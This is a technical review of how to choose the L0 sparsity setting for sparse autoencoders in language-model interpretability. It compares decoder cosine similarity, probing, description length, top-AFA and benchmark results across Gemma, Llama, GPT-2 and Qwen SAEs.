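Plascencia's L1 SAEs are an extreme example of L0 being too high. Their codes were dense and their reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a learned direction and its closest feature was only 0.5 to 0.7. Good reconstruction therefore does not rule out an L0 that is too high.

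In the larger model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a higher L0 improved recall but reduced precision. Latents detected more occurrences of their features but also fired more often when the features were absent. No L0 kept both missed occurrences and false activations low. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels. These SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features, so even at the best L0 they could not match the perfect recovery in the 50-feature experiment.

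### Changing L0 during training

Starting training with too low an L0 can harm an SAE even if L0 is later corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, gradually changing L0 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps. The SAE that started at 20 recovered the features, but the one that started at 2 did not.

The second SAE presumably got stuck in a local minimum. The correct dictionary reconstructs the data better at an L0 of 11, but once the SAE's latents had become mixtures, no small change to them led to that dictionary. If a latent starts out with little mixing, the same training pressure can remove that mixing.

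It is safer to start training an SAE with an L0 that is too high and then lower it. People who train SAEs with a sparsity penalty often do this anyway by raising the penalty from zero to its full weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did so over the first 100 million tokens for their JumpReLU SAEs. The evidence comes from a toy model, and the gap between an L0 of 2 and an L0 of 11 is large, so it doesn't rule out recovery from a smaller shortfall.

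The final L0 of a published SAE isn't enough to judge whether the sparsity setting did harm. Two SAEs with the same width, training data and final L0 can have different dictionaries if one of them passed through a much lower L0 early in training.

### The best L0 depends on the width

A narrow SAE can't represent every active feature, so its best L0 is below the number of features active in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained the SAEs with 25 latents from the previous section on these 50 features, at L0 values from 1 to 20. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features, rather than near 11.

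Someone training an SAE should therefore choose the width first and then look for an L0 that suits it. Llama Scope, for example, uses one L0 for two widths at each layer. That L0 can't be ideal for both widths unless the wider SAE's additional latents represent only features that rarely fire.

How much the best L0 rises with SAE width depends on how rare the additional features are. In the toy model, the less frequent half of the features still fires often enough to raise the best L0 from 7.6 to 11. In a language model, the features that a wider SAE adds are probably much rarer. If an SAE gains 16,000 latents for features that each fire on one token in 10,000, the expected number of active features per token rises by only 1.6. The best L0 could then be similar across a wide range of widths.

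Chanin and Garriga-Alonso considered an L0 of 25 good for most of the SAEs with 4,096 latents in their benchmark, where the true L0 is 34. This agrees in direction with the toy result, but they judged it roughly from their plots to choose a setting for further tests.

### Mixed latents and steering

Published results for steering with SAE latents have often been disappointing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 is part of the reason. If a latent contains several features, adding its direction activates all of them together, possibly in a combination that never occurs in the model's training data. Their example is a token that would have to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at the same time.

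Negative components could also cause problems. A latent that contains a negative amount of an anti-correlated feature pushes the activation away from that feature even when the feature is absent, and the opposite of a feature's direction may not have any meaning in the model.

This is a conjecture, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran no steering experiments. Mixing changes the direction that steering adds, but it is unknown whether this changes the model's output enough to explain the poor results. Absorption or an SAE that is too narrow could have similar effects.

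In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to examine the related assumption that more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. But a latent can be easy to describe and still contain small amounts of other features. A direct test of the conjecture would be to train SAEs that differ only in L0 and compare how well each steers the same concepts.

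## Searching for L0 with decoder cosine similarity

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing the features. They proposed decoder pairwise cosine similarity ($c_{\text{dec}}$), which measures how much the decoder directions of an SAE overlap on average. When many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap more, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest near the L0 that causes the least mixing.

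A search for L0 then has four steps:

1. Fix the layer, the width and the training method, and train an SAE at each of a range of L0 values.
2. Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each SAE from its decoder weights.
3. Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 and find the elbow, the point below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises steeply.
4. Where labelled tasks exist, run k-sparse probes on the same SAEs and check that they score best near the elbow.

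The range in step 1 has to be wide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined Gemma 2 2B SAEs with L0 values from 10 to 2,000.

### How mixing raises the measure

For an SAE with $h$ latents and decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_h$,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

The average covers every pair of latents, and the absolute value stops positive and negative overlaps from cancelling out. The calculation takes a few lines of code and needs no text or labels. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, but one matrix multiplication computes all their cosine similarities.

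Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing raises the measure in a simple case (Theorem G.1). Each latent has its own feature $\mathbf{f}_i$, and there is one further feature $\mathbf{g}$ without a latent. All the features are perpendicular. In a clean SAE, latent $i$ has the decoder direction $\mathbf{f}_i$. In a mixed SAE, its direction is

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\;\mathbf{f}_i + \gamma_i\,\mathbf{g}$$

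where $\gamma_i$ is the amount of $\mathbf{g}$ in the latent. The clean directions are perpendicular to each other, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. In the mixed SAE, the cosine between latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero as soon as two latents contain some of $\mathbf{g}$.

For example, suppose two latents point along $\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.3\,\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 + 0.3\,\mathbf{g}$. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{1.09}$, so their cosine is $0.09/1.09 \approx 0.083$. If one of them contained $-0.3\,\mathbf{g}$ instead, the cosine would be $-0.083$, which counts the same.

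The overlap is larger if the shared feature has its own latent, as it did in the five-feature experiment where L0 was too low. If four latents each contain 0.3 units of feature 0 and a fifth represents feature 0 alone, the fifth has a cosine of about 0.29 with each of the others, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the five is about 0.16. An L0 that is too high can produce the same kind of overlap. The previous section's degenerate pair, $\mathbf{f}_1 - 0.3\,\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, has a cosine of about −0.29.

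### How much mixing it takes to change the measure

In superposition, even correct directions overlap. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of about $1/d$, which gives an average absolute value of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical chance overlap is a cosine of about 0.017. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic mixing to stand out from chance overlaps, but that depends on how much mixing there is. Mixing adds a cosine equal to the product of the two latents' shares of the common feature, so it exceeds the typical chance overlap only if each share is more than about 0.14.

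Averaging over all pairs weakens the signal further. If a tenth of the latents in a Gemma SAE contained 0.3 units of the same feature, only one pair in a hundred would be affected, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by about 4%. A steep rise therefore means that mixing is widespread, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ can stay flat even when there is serious mixing in a few hundred latents.

The baseline of 0.017 for random directions isn't a target either. A language model may represent related concepts with similar directions, and the correct dictionary would then score higher. An incorrect dictionary can score far lower. If an SAE with 32,768 latents used only 2,304 perpendicular directions and repeated each one about 14 times, its $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be about 0.0004. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing SAEs that differ in L0 and little else.

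Decoder cosine similarity also can't distinguish hedging from absorption. Two child latents that have fully absorbed the same parent have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and absorption becomes more common at low L0, so it may account for part of the rise in similarity there. This matters little for choosing L0, since both errors are reasons to raise it.

Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only decoder directions, it gives no information about when latents fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder direction matches a known target but that almost never fire for it, because TopK selects other latents instead. Any measure based on the decoder alone would count these latents as correct, which is one reason to include probing in the procedure.

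### The minimum in toy models

In the toy model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values from 2 to 25, with five random seeds each. The average $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also lowest at the true L0 when the features overlapped slightly.

They obtained a similar result with another measure, the $n$th decoder projection. To compute it, they subtract the decoder offset from each of the $b$ inputs in a batch and project the result onto each of the $h$ decoder directions. They then sort all $b \times h$ projections from highest to lowest and take the value at position $n \times b$. Most features are absent from any given input, so a clean latent should usually have a projection close to zero. A latent that mixes many features has larger projections, because most inputs contain at least one of those features.

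With $n$ set to 12 or 18, this score was also lowest at an L0 of 11 and almost flat just above that value. On language models, $n$ close to half the number of latents gave the best results, but the idea behind the score doesn't easily justify this choice. With 32,768 latents and $n$ = 16,000, the score is almost the median projection. If the projections were symmetric around zero, the score would be near zero however widely they spread, so it partly measures whether the projections are off-centre. $c_{\text{dec}}$ avoids this problem because it has no $n$ to choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider neither measure better and recommend trying both.

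### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

On real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the measures with k-sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark of more than 100 labelled tasks. All the SAEs had 32,768 latents, and the training text came from the Pile.

| Model and layer | Training method | Tokens per SAE | Where the measures level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Elbow near an L0 of 200 |
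| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Elbow near 200, with a clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK and JumpReLU | 1 billion | About 200 to 250 |

Both measures rose sharply at low L0 in every sweep. For layer 5 of Gemma and for Llama, SAEs were trained with three random seeds at each L0. In both cases, probing with 16 latents worked best near the elbow.

The agreement is good evidence that the rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ at low L0 reflects real damage, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels and the SAEs were not trained on the probing tasks. The rise is also consistent with the toy models, where it accompanied mixing that could be checked against the true features.

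The evidence that this method can identify a particular L0 is weaker. At layer 5 of Gemma, the $n$th decoder projection had a long shallow stretch at L0s above the elbow. Its minimum lay in that stretch, so choosing the minimum would have given a higher L0 than the one that was best for probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore rely on the elbow, which stayed in about the same place for every $n$ they tried, but they have no formula for it and judge it from the plot. They also settled on the elbow, and on $n$ near half the width, after seeing which choices matched the probing results, so these sweeps can't independently test those rules.

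$c_{\text{dec}}$ also tended to favour a somewhat lower L0 than the $n$th decoder projection. At layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ better matched probing with a single latent, while the projection score better matched probing with 16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know whether this difference means anything. If it does, the best L0 depends partly on whether a concept should have one latent or may be spread over several.

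### BatchTopK and JumpReLU at different L0 values

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the toy experiment with JumpReLU SAEs, using a training method from Anthropic and varying the sparsity penalty. L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties, rather than falling steadily as the penalty rose.

A likely reason is that features in the toy model are easy to separate from noise. Their strengths are mostly close to 1, so leaving out a real feature adds about 1 to the squared error, while leaving out a false activation adds very little. Any penalty between these two amounts removes the false activations and keeps the real ones. In a language model, features can have any strength, however weak, so L0 may fall steadily as the penalty increases, without a plateau.

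At layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly at low L0, with high projection scores and poor probing results. At high L0, BatchTopK SAEs got much worse at probing, while JumpReLU SAEs declined less and their projection scores rose little. With JumpReLU, the projection score had a clear minimum only for $n$ = 16,000. It is therefore harder to tell from these plots when the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE is too high, but setting it too high also does less harm.

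The suggested explanation is that a JumpReLU SAE can adjust each latent's threshold separately, while the single threshold of a BatchTopK SAE receives no gradient from the loss. The trained weights fit this explanation. As L0 increased, the BatchTopK threshold fell, which lets more latents fire, while the average JumpReLU threshold rose. The JumpReLU thresholds also spread further apart, as expected if training adjusts each one separately. But the encoder offsets of the JumpReLU SAEs also increased with L0, so the higher thresholds may partly compensate for them.

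The two methods also have different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU replaces the count of active latents with a smooth penalty, and its gradients reach the encoder through the thresholds as well. Giving a BatchTopK SAE separate thresholds and changing nothing else would be a more direct test.

### One L0 for thousands of latents

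To see what lies behind the projection score, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted histograms of the projections for four BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma:

| L0 | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|
| 10 | Wide bell curve around zero |
| 200 | Much narrower peak around zero |
| 750 | Even narrower peak, plus a large hump that starts above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide bell curve around zero |

The curves at L0s of 10 and 2,000 are wide, as one would expect if most latents mixed several features. At 2,000, the SAE has almost as many active latents as Gemma has dimensions, so it can reconstruct nearly any activation without finding the right directions.

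The result at 750 doesn't fit a simple scale from too low to too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents became cleaner than at 200 while others became more mixed. If so, a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

The toy model in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* gives some support to this idea. The model has 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, and the SAE trained on it is a BatchTopK SAE with 20 latents. In a training run where the SAE's L0 fell from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were the most damaged while L0 was above 5, and the latents for common features broke once it dropped below 5. This suggests that rare and common features are sensitive to different errors in L0. If a dictionary has no L0 that suits every latent, the best setting depends on which concepts matter most to the user.

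The hump at 750 does not prove mixing, because latents that fire correctly also have large projections. Even an ideal dictionary would have a group of values well above zero. At an L0 of 750, about 2.3% of latents are active on an average input, compared with 0.6% at 200, and some of the hump may consist of these. Settling the question would require separating active from inactive latents in the histogram, or testing individual latents against labelled concepts.

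### Setting L0 during training

A sweep takes a lot of compute. Training ten SAEs on 500 million tokens each takes 5 billion tokens for one layer and one width, even with a single seed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same number of tokens for training its SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to adjust L0 automatically in a single training run. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 by an amount $\delta$ and estimates how the measure $m$ responds:

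$$g = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is $c_{\text{dec}}$ or the projection score, averaged over the last 10 training steps to reduce noise. An optimiser then uses the slope $g$ to choose the next L0.

Decoder cosine similarity responds slowly to a change in L0, so the search can overshoot. Above the correct L0, it is nearly flat and gives little guidance. The search also has to start at a high L0 and lower it slowly, because an SAE may not recover from a very low L0.

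To keep L0 moving down through the flat region, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replace the slope $g$ with $g - 0.1\,|g|$, which appears to have the wrong sign. An optimiser that minimises $m$ moves L0 in the opposite direction to the slope, so a more negative slope would push L0 up. Adding $0.1\,|g|$ would have the effect they describe. They also limit the slope to between −1 and 1 and keep each change in L0 within set bounds.

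The method worked very well in toy models. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because the starting L0, the learning rate and the limits on each change all affected the outcome. Choosing those settings could take as many training runs as the sweep the method was meant to replace.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes another option when the true L0 is unknown: training one SAE on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. In the model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, the two values were 4 and 8. With equal weights, the latents still mixed in some of the most common feature. When the high-L0 error had 20 times the weight, the SAE recovered every feature. Apparently, the low-L0 error ruled out the degenerate solutions that a high L0 allows, and the high-L0 error removed the pressure to mix features. But the true L0 was already known to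 lie between 4 and 8, and finding the right weight required comparing the latents with the true features.

### Whether public SAEs have too low an L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They collected the L0 of every SAE that is on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and has an L0 listed in the SAELens software library. Most were below 100, whereas their own sweep on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B suggested an L0 of 200 to 250.

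Later releases and studies show how far this still holds. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind (2025) presented its next suite, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It has SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The SAEs of He and colleagues cover three sizes of Qwen3.

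| SAEs | Language model | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as used in *HalluSAE* | Gemma 2 9B | 25 to 42 |
| Gemma Scope 2, small | Gemma 3 | 10 to 20 |
| Gemma Scope 2, medium | Gemma 3 | 30 to 60 |
| Gemma Scope 2, large | Gemma 3 | 60 to 150 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B | 80 and 160 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-4B | 80 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-8B | 160 |

The Gemma Scope 2 ranges are targets from Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives a range of 90 to 150 for the largest setting. All values in the table are below 200.

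People sometimes choose even lower settings. Google recommends the medium SAEs for most tasks, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that these exist only for some layers, while the small and large SAEs cover every layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used the small SAEs, with an L0 of 10 to 20, to test whether written descriptions of latents hold across languages, scripts and rewordings. Its main result was the same at other L0 values, so a low L0 doesn't invalidate every study that uses one.

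The later suites therefore support the observation that public SAEs have a lower L0 than the values that did best in the sweeps. It is less certain that their L0 is too low, because the sweeps cover only three layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, at a single width. The evidence that L0 is too low is strongest for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and the best L0 for Gemma 3 or Qwen3 could be higher or lower. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were also trained with a Matryoshka loss, unlike the SAEs in the sweeps.

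He et al. found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained, although it generally brought Qwen3's predictions with the SAE inserted closer to those of the original model. Neither result shows whether the latents mix features, so reconstruction results don't settle which L0 to use.

For the layers where Gemma Scope 2 has all three L0 settings at the same width, anyone can compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ from the published weights. Three points are too few to locate an elbow. But if $c_{\text{dec}}$ were much lower for the large setting than for the medium one, that would be evidence that the recommended L0 is too low for that layer.

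## Other criteria for choosing L0 and where they disagree

Decoder cosine similarity suggested an L0 of roughly 200 in the sweeps on Gemma and Llama. Other criteria suggest values from about 25 to more than 2,000.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each input, lists the active latents and their values. With enough inputs, the one-off cost of the decoder hardly matters. If the SAE has $h$ latents and each value takes $B$ bits, an input costs at most about

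$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 h)$$

where $\log_2 h$ is the number of bits needed to pick out one latent among $h$.

The paper's example is a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, each active latent takes $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, so an input takes 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 components directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one active latent per input, but would take about 2,006 bits by the same formula, nearly all of them to identify that latent. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE uses the fewest bits, although the comparison slightly favors it, since it explains only 93% of the variance and the alternatives are exact.

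This formula penalizes width, unlike a plot of reconstruction against L0. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling would reduce the total number of bits only if it lowered L0 from 65 to 62 or less at the same reconstruction error.

To choose an SAE this way, Ayonrinde and colleagues:

1. Set a maximum reconstruction error.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that meet it.
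3. Round the latent activations as coarsely as the maximum error allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded activations, which is the average number of bits needed to send them, and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

They tried this on MNIST, images of handwritten digits, using BatchTopK SAEs with a squared error of about 0.015 and roughly 5 bits per value. Wide SAEs with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits, and narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

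This result is encouraging, but it concerns images rather than a language model's activations. The L0 of 65 in the GPT-2 example came from an existing SAE, not from a search.

### Whether short descriptions avoid absorption

A lower L0 doesn't always mean a shorter description. Suppose two features each fire on 20% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both. The three latents lower L0 from 0.40 to 0.36, but they raise the number of bits needed to encode which latents fire from 1.44 to 1.51. If the features fire together on 16% of inputs instead of 4%, the three latents need only 1.12 bits. Minimizing description length therefore works against this kind of splitting when features are weakly correlated and favors it when they are strongly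 correlated.

Hierarchical features are a harder case. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a code that sends the child only when the parent is active always needs fewer bits than the absorbed code. An ordinary SAE has no such arrangement, however, and the procedure above adds up the latents' costs separately. With the firing rates from the first toy model of absorption (25% for the parent and 5% for the child), the costs of sending which latents fire are:

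| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, latents sent separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Absorbed, latents sent separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Faithful, child sent only when the parent is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |

For an ordinary SAE, description length favours absorption here, just as a sparsity penalty does. It would favour the faithful dictionary only if the code accounted for the hierarchy.

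### The problem of equal reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a given width, because it can only be used to compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes that error.

One possible answer is that the formal definition selects an SAE at any width, because it only requires the error to stay below a limit. But at a fixed width, the quantity it minimizes is lower whenever L0 is lower, so it will usually select the sparsest SAE within that limit. The user's choice of limit then largely determines L0.

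That choice can also lead to a wrong dictionary. In the toy model with 50 features, the mixed SAE trained at an L0 of 5 would meet an error limit of 3. At 7 bits per value, its description would take about 63 bits, compared with 139 for the correct SAE with an L0 of 11.

The method also requires a series of training runs. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss instead. Some researchers who worked on *SAEBench* explored an evaluation based on description length, but it isn't among the benchmark's eight measures.

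### Matching the length of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, choose the number of active latents separately for each input, using a method called approximate feature activation (AFA). If an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of unit directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with strengths $a_i$, its squared length is

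$$\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero, so the vector of strengths has the same length as the activation, and we know that length. If every active feature also had a strength of 1, the squared length would equal the number of active features.

Their activation function, top-AFA, sorts the latents by strength and keeps adding them until their combined length is as close as possible to that of the input. If the input has a length of 4 and the strongest latents have values of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the first two have a combined length of $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$ and the first three $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so three latents fire. An extra term in the training loss, $(\|\mathbf{a}\| - \|\mathbf{x}\|)^2$, penalises any difference between the two lengths.

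Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this approximation. If no two decoder directions have an absolute cosine above $\varepsilon$, then

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \|\mathbf{a}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)}$$

The upper limit only holds if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(h-1)$. Their SAEs for GPT-2 Small have 12,288 latents, so every cosine would have to be below about 0.00008. With that many directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least about 0.035, so the theorem guarantees no upper limit for these SAEs. The approximation may still work on average if positive and negative overlaps cancel, but features with related meanings may have similar directions, and their overlaps would then add up.

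### Why the method gives a high L0

On layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small, top-AFA SAEs had an L0 of 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 at the recommended weight of 1/32 for the extra loss term. That is well over twice the number of dimensions in the activation. Results for layer 6 show how much L0 depends on this weight:

| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 32 | 0.063 |
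| BatchTopK | 256 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.000185 |

A likely reason for the high values is that different numbers of latents can have the same combined length. For example, one latent with a value of 4 and sixteen latents with a value of 1 both have a combined length of 4. The loss doesn't favour the single latent, and reconstruction usually improves when more latents fire, so training can spread each activation over many weak latents. Positive overlaps have a similar effect. Two latents that both have a value of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 add up to a vector of length 1.73, but the method calculates their combined length as only 1.41, so the rule requires more latents even though the two may already reconstruct the input.

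Lee and colleagues say the method removes the need to tune $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the weight of the extra term may control L0 instead of $k$, and that the resulting L0 is much higher than people usually consider practical. The table supports both points. The weight's effect also varies between layers, as a weight of 1/128 gave an L0 of 315 at layer 6 but 1,534 at layer 7. Lee and colleagues say it remains an open question why other weights perform worse than 1/32.

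Top-AFA's claimed advantage in reconstruction is also weak evidence for its chosen L0. At layer 6, top-AFA at its best weight had practically the same error as BatchTopK, which used half as many active latents.

In a later comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), Top-AFA's L0 settled at about 1,184, while most of the other SAEs had an L0 near 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 98.6% for JumpReLU at about a third of the L0.

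### Detecting first letters with one latent

In their study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues also measured how well single Gemma Scope latents detect the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to that of a linear probe. No SAE matched the probe, but the average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

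SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to show the reverse, so F1 peaked in between. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating that peak as the optimal L0, because the pattern also varied from letter to letter.

The peak is still far below the L0 of about 200 that did best on the broad probing benchmark. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

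- **Layer.** The two Gemma layers in the probing sweeps, 5 and 12, both belong to the group in which first-letter detection did best at 25 to 50. Depth therefore doesn't explain the gap.
- **Width.** The probing SAEs had 32,768 latents, which lies between the two Gemma Scope widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. Width is unlikely to explain much.
- **Training method.** Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, and the sweeps used mostly BatchTopK. But the sweep at layer 12 included JumpReLU SAEs too, and they also did well near 200. Other differences in training, such as Anthropic's version of the JumpReLU loss, could still matter.
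- **Task.** The first-letter test covers 26 closely related concepts, while the benchmark has more than 100 tasks. The best L0 for spelling may be unusual.
- **Scoring.** If any firing counts as a detection, as the fall in precision suggests, weak false activations lower the first-letter score. A trained probe can learn to ignore weak activations, and with 16 latents it can also catch cases that the best latent misses.

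Differences in task and scoring seem the most likely explanations. Probing with 16 latents probably isn't the main one, since probing with a single latent at layer 12 also did best at an L0 far above 50. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show how much each difference contributes.

### How SAEBench's other measures change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 1,000, far beyond the usual range. Automated interpretability scores often improved as L0 fell, perhaps because a latent that fires rarely is easier to describe, but loss-recovered scores improved as L0 rose.

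Three other measures test whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. RAVEL swaps some latent values between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that relies on gender to recognise professions, and checks whether zeroing a few latents removes the bias.

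RAVEL and TPP scores were better at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. Their explanation fits the mixing at low L0 in toy models, but it is incomplete at best, because SCR, which is closely related to TPP, did best at moderate L0 values.

Sparse probing scores were also highest at moderate L0 in some cases, but they varied little. At a width of about 65,000, the best results with a single latent came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. The benchmark's last measure, unlearning, tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology. It is of little use for choosing L0, because Gemma 2 2B scored well enough on only one of the available tests for that test to be used.

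Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They chose this range by judgement rather than calculation, since they argue that any single score combining the measures would need arbitrary weights. They advise comparing new training methods at L0 values from 20 to 200, but RAVEL and TPP scores were highest outside that range.

L0 also affects which training method looks best. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, but most methods reconstructed about equally well between 100 and 500. At an L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on most measures of concept detection and separation, but they often lost that advantage at higher values.

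### Synthetic benchmarks with known features

In their large synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged an L0 of 25 to be good for most SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and reports better feature recovery at 100 than at 20 for all four training methods it covers:

| Training method | Recovery at an L0 of 20 | Recovery at an L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
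| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The score is the average cosine between each true feature and the closest learned direction. Two settings are too few to locate the best value, which could lie anywhere between them or above 100. The score also doesn't depend on when latents fire, so it doesn't reflect the loss of precision that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at high L0. Even when the true features are known, the preferred L0 may depend on whether the aim is to recover directions or to detect features reliably.

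*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this synthetic data to test SAE benchmarks. It applies them to 35 SAEs, trained with five methods at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. For comparison, it adds SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect SAE built from the first 4,096 true features. The perfect SAE is a useful check on any criterion in this section, because a criterion that scores it below a trained SAE is a poor guide to L0.

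### Comparing the criteria

The values below come from different models, widths and training methods, so averaging them would make little sense. For Gemma 2 2B, the evidence for an L0 below 50 comes mainly from first-letter detection and automated interpretability. Neither is a good reason to go that low for general use, because first-letter detection covers only spelling and automated interpretability can give high scores to latents that mix features. The very high values from top-AFA are no better supported, because that method doesn't check whether latents match features.

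| Criterion | Labels needed | L0 favoured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | No | Intermediate on MNIST; no value selected for a language model | Depends on the chosen error limit and can reward absorption |
| Top-AFA | No | About 2,040 to 2,100 on GPT-2 Small | Length doesn't determine the number of features, and the loss weight changes L0 |
| Decoder cosine similarity | No | About 200 to 250 | The elbow is judged by eye, and the curve can be flat above it |
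| Broad k-sparse probing | Yes | About 200 | Covers only concepts with labels |
| First-letter F1 | Yes | 25 to 50 in early layers, 50 to 100 in later ones | One narrow task, with differences between letters |
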